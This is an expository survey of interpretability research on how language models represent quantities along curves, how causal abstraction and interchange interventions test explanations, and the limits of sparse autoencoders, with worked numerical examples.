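*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of a curve much further, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many emails and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a language model has to count the characters in each line, although its input is a list of tokens with no character counts.

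In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This looks like strong evidence for a single direction, but a curve can give the same result. Suppose a network stored the count $n$ at

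$$h(n) = \left(\cos 2n^\circ,\ \sin 2n^\circ,\ \frac{n}{100}\right)$$

These points form a helix. A probe that multiplies the third coordinate by 100 recovers $n$ exactly but does not reveal the other two coordinates.

The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 to see the shape. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The points form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions, and they twist further in the other three. The researchers also found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts. Two were active at "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. Combining neighbouring features reproduces the curve closely, but it takes ten features to describe one quantity.

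Next came the interventions. When the researchers removed the subspace that contains the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to some other number $c$, by exchanging averages:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Doing this within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

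### Comparing the count with the width

The model also needs the line width, so at each line break it stores the width of the completed line on another curve. An attention head then compares the count with this width. Its query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A circle shows why this works. Put count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees and width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two is

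$$\cos\big(2(k - i) - 10\big)^\circ$$

The head attends most to the previous line break when $k - i = 5$, meaning five characters remain on the line, whether the lines are 40 or 140 characters wide.

One such head in Haiku gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so a single head isn't enough. The model uses several heads with different offsets, each of which best distinguishes values in a different range. Their combined output traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes, with 92% of its variation in two dimensions. Swapping one average on this curve for another also changed whether the model broke the line.

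In the last step, the model compares the characters remaining, $r$, with the length of the next word, $\ell$. Late in the model, the two quantities occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces and their curves are only slightly bent. If $r$ were stored along $(1, 0)$ and $\ell$ along $(0, 1)$, the activation would be $(r, \ell)$, and the direction $(-1, 1)$ would give the reading $\ell - r$. A positive reading means the word doesn't fit. In the example, 8 characters remain and "aluminum" needs 9 with its space, so the reading is 1.

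The researchers fitted a flat boundary of this kind to average activations. On real text, it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. The right angle doesn't need to be exact, because linear probes can also separate features whose directions aren't orthogonal.

Several heads also work together to build the count. Each important head in the first layer roughly estimates it from the number of tokens since the last line break, their average length of about four characters, and a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the sum of the outputs follows a curve. An estimate from five of these heads had an $R^2$ of 0.93, and one from eleven heads in the first two layers had 0.97.

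The researchers used this account to predict correctly how to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. Of the 180 pairs of characters the researchers tried, most had a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code.

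The study does not explain some steps, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The researchers first used probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary features.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the measurements on models that anyone can download. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters per line and probed each layer:

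| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in three dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (several sizes for line breaks) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the stronger models, the counts lie in order along smooth curves. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the models' training data matter more.

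Also unlike in Haiku, the curves fit mostly into three dimensions instead of six, and the probes never worked best in the first two layers. The choice of data may partly explain these differences. When every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters so far almost determines the number remaining, so a probe trained to predict one could be detecting the other. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results support the claim that other models have the curve, but not the account of how they use it.

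### Why not one direction, or 150?

Suppose a model stored the count along a single direction. Neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation would undo much of this difference in length, because it brings vectors to a standard scale. Comparing the count with the width would also be awkward, because the dot product of a count stored as $i$ and a width stored as $k$ is proportional to $ik$, which has no peak where $i$ is just below $k$.

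At the other extreme, a model could give each count its own orthogonal direction, but this would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. The vector for 41 would also be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the one for 120, so a small counting error would be as harmful as a large one.

A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. Its points can all have similar lengths, with neighbouring counts close together and distant counts far apart. Gurnee and colleagues found that using so few dimensions has a side effect they call ringing. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero, then rises above it again. They saw the same pattern when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest.

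Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give another advantage, which is that bending a curve into more dimensions lets later layers read more functions of the quantity linearly. If a network stores $z$, a number between 0 and 1, along a line, every linear reading either rises or falls steadily. If it stores $(z, z^2)$, the direction $(1, -1)$ gives

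$$z - z^2$$

which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. A neuron could use this reading to detect medium values in one step.

The straight-line distance between two points on a curve can be a poor guide to how different their values are. Modell and colleagues prove that distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values if the cosine between nearby points depends smoothly on how far apart their values are. In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along their curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. In Mistral, the curves for months and days look like circles in two dimensions but bend noticeably in a third.

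### How word statistics make circles

These arguments explain why a curve is useful, but not how training produces one. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* explains straight directions using attributes that take two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends this approach to continuous quantities such as the time of year. Its main assumption is that how often two months are mentioned together, compared with chance, depends only on the time between them.

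Four seasons are enough to show the idea. Suppose the table of word statistics contains 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The dot products of these embeddings reproduce the table exactly:

$$\text{spring} = (1, 0), \quad \text{summer} = (0, 1), \quad \text{autumn} = (-1, 0), \quad \text{winter} = (0, -1)$$

They lie on a circle in the right order. In general, for words spaced evenly around a cycle, the best vectors consist of waves:

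$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\ a_1\sin \pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots\big)$$

Here $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the cycle. If the statistics decay exponentially with distance, as they roughly do for months and years, the slowest wave is the largest. Its two coordinates make the circle, and the faster, smaller waves make the ripples in further dimensions. Historical years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The predicted shapes match those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

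The waves also explain how a linear probe can read a date from a curve, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \frac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

At $x = 0.5$, the first three terms give 0.42, and further terms bring the sum closer to 0.5.

The circle doesn't depend on texts that mention two months together. When the researchers blanked every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months around a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" are seasonal, and their entries contain enough information to place the months. For a similar reason, the gender direction remains after direct pairs such as "king" and "queen" are removed.

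The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers. They also can't directly explain the curve in the line-breaking study, because a count of 42 characters isn't a word with its own statistics. But the same mathematics applies to any set of vectors whose similarity depends only on the distance between the values they represent. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves explain nearly as much of the variation in Haiku's curve as the best possible set of the same number of dimensions, with a gap of at most 10%.

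### Onion codes

All these curves can still meet Olah's two criteria, so they refute only the claim that each feature needs just one dimension.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious counterexample. The researchers trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, store them in one vector and repeat them. In the smallest networks, a symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs in the sequence, and the vector's length encodes the symbol's position.

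Suppose the symbol A is $(1, 0)$ and B is $(0, 1)$, and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. It then stores the sequence A, B, B as

$$(1, 0) + 0.1 \times (0, 1) + 0.01 \times (0, 1) = (1,\ 0.11)$$

The largest part of the vector is A, so the network outputs A first. It then removes that part, which leaves $(0, 0.11)$. B is now the largest part, so the network outputs B and removes $(0, 0.1)$. That leaves $(0, 0.01)$, so it outputs B again. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next.

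The vector is still a sum, but the code doesn't meet Olah's second criterion, because making B's contribution ten times longer moves B from third place to second instead of making B more intense. No subspace holds the third symbol alone, and the researchers' linear probes failed to recover the sequence, as did nonlinear probes designed to read all the symbols at once. Only probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded.

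The researchers then tried to replace one symbol with another in the stored vector. They compared three methods, which assume a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or an onion. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements by the size of the network's vector:

| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
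| Subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks may use onions because they have few dimensions. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would require 270 directions in 48 or 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions. The larger networks have enough dimensions for separate subspaces and use them.

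The onion method also works on the larger networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for onions in small networks is strong because the linear methods fail there. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates that admit new symbols close one after another or gradually in all the networks, and that the onion method can imitate either pattern.

This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but its relevance to language models is less clear. An onion suits a task that needs the symbols in a fixed order, but language models often need information in no particular order. The researchers didn't look for onions in transformers. They point out that large models also have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions, so similar codes might be useful there.

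### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, a steering vector that moves an activation in a straight line will take it off the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps along each path.

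The model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path. Part of this effect would occur even on a perfect circle. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the vector has 22% of its original length. Points whose angle is nearest to Tuesday or Wednesday make up 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc.

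The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention. Lower numbers are better:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent like the fitted curve. For days of the week, the paths matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for the concept of age, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions of the subspace in which the researchers had fitted the curve, so it might have missed quite different paths elsewhere.

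Both kinds of path begin and end at the same activations, so the experiment shows an advantage only for the steps in between. Someone who just wants to change Monday to Thursday could still do it with one straight jump. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of an ordered quantity for which a jump is often enough. When language models are asked about a list such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear.", they represent which fact the question is about by its place in the list. In lists of four facts, adding a fixed vector for a change such as first to second made the model answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

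In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) extended curved steering to traits such as power-seeking, which don't obviously fall on a circle or scale. Their method outperformed straight steering on many of these traits in two small models. In artificial data with controlled curvature, the advantage was greatest when the curvature was high.

Their direct evidence that the models' activations are curved is weaker. They compared the shortest distance along a learned surface with the straight-line distance and found ratios well above 1. But they measured the straight lines in the compressed coordinates of another set of networks, and their measure of distance also grows where those networks disagree. The high ratios could therefore come partly from how they measured distance.

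### Tangent spaces

Researchers want to find curved features without guessing in advance what the curve represents. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, propose a test based on the tangent space, the flat region that best matches the possible activations close to a given one. If a feature is a single direction whose strength can vary, the activation can move a little further along that direction, so the feature's vector lies in its own tangent space. On a circle of fixed size, by contrast, an activation at $(1, 0)$ can move only along $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to its own vector.

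They tried the test on a small network that did two jobs at once. It used circles to add numbers modulo 53 and straight directions to reproduce a list of eight numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the part at right angles to the tangent space, it could still add but could no longer reproduce the list.

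The test can miss a curved feature whose strength also varies. If the circle can grow, the activation at $(1, 0)$ can move outwards as well as around the circle, so its vector lies in the tangent space. GPT-2's circle for the days of the week appears to be an example, since its radius varies with intensity. Mackey and colleagues describe the split as approximate.

In language models, reading each part of the activation with the Jacobian lens gave mixed results. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone was at least as readable as the whole activation in all six sets of tests. But for intermediate results in arithmetic, the part at right angles was more readable than the whole in OLMo-2 7B, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B each part alone was less readable than the whole.

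A model that represents a concept as a curve may still process it with linear operations. Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2026 that models interact with the counting curve mainly in this way. Much of the line-breaking account is compatible with their argument, because rotating a curve, adding the outputs of several heads and separating two cases with a flat boundary are all linear operations.

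## When does a direction explain what a network does?

GPT-2 stores the days of the week around a circle but can't work out which day comes two days after Monday. The circle therefore describes how the model represents the days but doesn't explain any calculation. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku went further, because the researchers could predict how a different character count would change what the model did, then change the count and check.

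Many interpretability researchers require an explanation to specify what the output would be if the represented quantity had another value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who held that a causal explanation identifies what would have made a difference to the result.

A list of a network's weights would meet this standard, since anyone can use them to compute the effect of changing any activation. But nobody understands a model by reading billions of numbers, so an explanation also has to be simpler than the network and pick out the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

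### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turn the standard into an experiment. They imagine a network that receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$:

$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z$$

Suppose researchers suspect that a group of neurons $L$ holds the intermediate sum $S$. They can test this with an interchange intervention:

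1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at $L$.
3. Run it on the base input again, but put the saved activation at $L$ and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

In the algorithm, the same swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$. Other hypotheses about $L$ predict other outputs:

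| What $L$ holds | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| $x + y$ | 12 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The complete sum, $x + y + z$ | 15 |
| Something that later layers don't use | 6 |

A single output of 12 could be a coincidence. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair, and for the corresponding swaps of $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of its variables. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the two outputs match.

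Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and BERT judged 88% of the pairs correctly. They hypothesized that BERT works out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and uses these relations to reach its answer. For each candidate location, they tried swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples. The hypothesized algorithm matched BERT only on some subsets of the examples, but these were much larger than the subsets for an older kind of network that judged 46% of the pairs correctly.

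They also trained probes to predict the relation between the sentences' object phrases. The probes succeeded at nearly every location, even after a correction for memorisation, but the swaps worked at only a few. The network therefore represented the relation at many locations where it did not use it.

### Searching for the right subspace

The 2021 method swaps whole groups of neurons, so it can fail when a network spreads a variable across neurons that also do other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Both inputs are 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

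$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive output means "true", and the output is positive (0.08) only when $p = q = 1$. With $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source, changing $p$ from false to true should make "p and q" true. If researchers assume that $h_1$ holds $p$ and swap it, the output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which means "false". But if they first rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which correctly means "true". The network holds $p$ separately, but along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ instead of in one neuron.

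Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. They rotate the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a variable with one dimension, the search amounts to finding a direction $v$ of length 1 for which

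$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

has the predicted effect. The method needs the size of the subspace in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size too.

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both don't. The algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the two results. The search found subspaces for these two intermediate results with 100% accuracy on the swaps used for fitting, where guessing would give 50%. A direct search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best.

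The researchers got another perfect score with BERT, which had to judge pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The variable was whether the first of the two words entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". But when they searched inside this subspace, it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. A subspace can therefore get a perfect score just because it contains enough information to determine a variable, even if the network has yet to compute that variable. The subspaces for matching pairs didn't split in this way.

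### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a different way in which a successful swap can mislead. They begin with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

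Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the base activation's component along $v$ with the source's adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced only the third neuron's activation with its source value. The difference between the inputs comes from the first neuron and the effect on the output comes from the second, although neither contributes to the output when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

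They then looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives milk to someone whose name the model must supply. The correct name is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The feedforward layer in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part, but distributed alignment search found a direction there that influenced the choice.

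Makelov and colleagues measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Feedforward layer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

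The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect the output. Such parts are common in this feedforward layer because its output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activities into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the result. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from all the later layers, so the researchers removed the part that has no effect on three important attention heads.

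In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers consider the residual stream safer for this kind of experiment because all the information at a position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feedforward layer.

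They found the same problem with facts. A learned direction in a feedforward layer could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain the earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing a layer's weights even when the model doesn't seem to store the fact there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that even the third neuron in the toy network fails the test. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they used only the connected part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

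This result depends on whether one rescales the connected part, which has a length of only about 0.45, to length 1. With rescaling, which the formula for the swap requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. But then the suspect direction passes too, because the network has a single output and the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. Either way, the test can't tell the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would make the two directions trade roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the feedforward layer with the residual stream.

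Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, because inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the swap in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They count that as a failure to find anything, whereas they often see accuracies of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a network often sends a signal through several components, so a single component can matter even if swapping it doesn't change the answer.

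The result of swapping the whole activation is harder to dismiss. If the feedforward layer normally carried the position signal, replacing everything in it should have replaced the signal too. The layer could hold two copies of the signal that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect to find similar directions in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate. Researchers can run the same swap whenever they find a direction inside one component, and the test doesn't depend on how they split the direction into parts.

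In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for a component to represent a property: its activity carries information about the property, the rest of the system uses this information, and the component can misrepresent the property. In the toy network, the first neuron carries information that nothing uses, and the second could affect the output but carries no information. Their combined direction appears to meet the first two criteria only because the swap joins the two neurons.

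An interchange intervention can also test for misrepresentation. After the swap in the adding example, $L$ holds 9 although the first two numbers are 1 and 2. The network outputs 12, as we would expect if it had got the first sum wrong and then added 3 correctly.

### If any mapping is allowed

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Since some networks use onion codes and other nonlinear representations, it seems natural to allow more flexible mappings between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

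- The possible inputs can be counted one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

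The adding example helps show why the result holds. If all 1,000 inputs produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can work like a lookup table. It can assign the value $x + y = 3$ to the activation for (1, 2, 3), whether or not the network ever adds those two numbers. When researchers change this value to 9, the mapping can convert the result back into an activation that makes the later layers output 12, because the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The same method works for an algorithm that adds $y$ and $z$ first, so both algorithms would get a perfect score and the experiment couldn't distinguish them.

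A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear mappings and compared them with rotations. On the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds the intermediate results mainly in earlier layers. Accuracy with nonlinear mappings was nearly perfect in every layer, so the conclusion about where the network holds these results depends on the restriction to rotations. Nonlinear mappings also reached more than 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

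They then used sentences like the one about Mary and John with four sizes of the language model Pythia. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear mappings could align the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

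The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping was almost perfectly accurate from the start, so its accuracy didn't indicate whether the model had learned anything. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

The simplest explanation is that a flexible mapping can learn to do the task itself, much as a powerful probe can. Rotations are less likely to do this, but they still can. Geiger and colleagues had also tested rotations on random networks in 2023 and found that accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher accuracy with a rotation than the model achieved on the task without intervention.

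The dilemma in their title is that researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow every mapping, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. Between these extremes, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one algorithm can fit a network through more than one mapping.

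### What justifies a linear mapping?

If the test would be empty without linearity, researchers need a reason to impose it. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. But much of the evidence for this comes from methods that assume linearity. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the study of how Llama adds days and months, points out that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search with rotations all measure a feature by projecting the activation onto a line. If all three find a feature, that is weak evidence that a nonlinear description wouldn't fit better. Lee and colleagues add that evidence of linearity for one feature or layer may not justify linear methods for another.

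The training results seem to favour linearity, because the rotations, unlike the flexible mappings, tracked the model's progress. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

Another reason to restrict the mapping is that treating more changes of coordinates as mere redescription leaves fewer properties to make claims about, as Yao and colleagues' work on angles illustrates. An arbitrary one-to-one mapping can scramble distances, angles and even straight lines, so a claim that holds under every such mapping doesn't describe how the network arranges its activations. This matters to someone interested in directions, but it doesn't show that the network's own variables lie along them.

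A more practical test is whether the mapping generalises. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The mapping had evidently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm depends only on their order. The researchers suggest that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis.

Testing a direction on new inputs can't detect every false explanation. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and the direction in GPT-2's feedforward layer still worked. A dormant pathway can generalise because it relies on a real difference between the inputs and a real route to the output.

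A useful mapping doesn't have to be linear. Csordás and colleagues used a nonlinear mapping to edit the onion codes in small GRUs, and it worked where linear ones almost always failed. They based its form on a specific hypothesis about how the network stores a sequence, so it was much less flexible than a general-purpose neural network.

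## Should explanations be built from neurons, directions or larger structures?

A researcher who wants to swap part of an activation must first choose which part. Geiger and colleagues began with groups of neurons and later searched for subspaces, but in both cases they already had an algorithm to test. Researchers often have no such algorithm, and then they need a list of parts that each make sense alone to build an account of how the model reached its answer. From 2023, many researchers took these parts from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In 2026 several groups returned to single neurons, which researchers can use without training a second network. Others argue that any list of separate parts leaves out how the parts combine.

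### What sparse autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues expressed the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer as sums of more than 4,000 learned directions. Many of these directions each responded to a single recognisable kind of text, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues learned sets of up to 34 million directions from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers.

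The best argument for dictionaries is that researchers don't have to know what they are looking for. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features to draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others on the "aluminum" prompt. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line fed into features for the distance from the limit. These, together with features for the planned next word, fed into features that predict a line break. The researchers found the steps of the calculation before they knew it involved curves.

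In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, Nanda agrees that sparse autoencoders work well for generating unexpected explanations, though his team lost confidence in them for other purposes.

### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary only approximates the activations, and the leftover error can greatly affect the model's predictions. Researchers measure this effect by replacing the real activations with the approximation and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this replacement at one layer typically made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

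Many papers had reported much better numbers because they compared the damage from the approximation with the damage from deleting the activation. Suppose a model's loss, its average prediction error, is 2.0, and deleting the activation raises it to 10. If the approximation gives a loss of 2.2, it recovers 97.5% of the difference. But if the model's developers had needed ten times the compute to get from 2.2 to 2.0, the model with the approximation performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Nanda replied that the estimate seemed right to him, though it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. The estimate applies to the dictionaries of 2024. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several approximations at once, which can add to the damage.

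A good reconstruction wouldn't show that a dictionary has found a language model's true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of those features to compare the dictionary with. Researchers can instead check whether a dictionary helps with some task, but the results have been disappointing.

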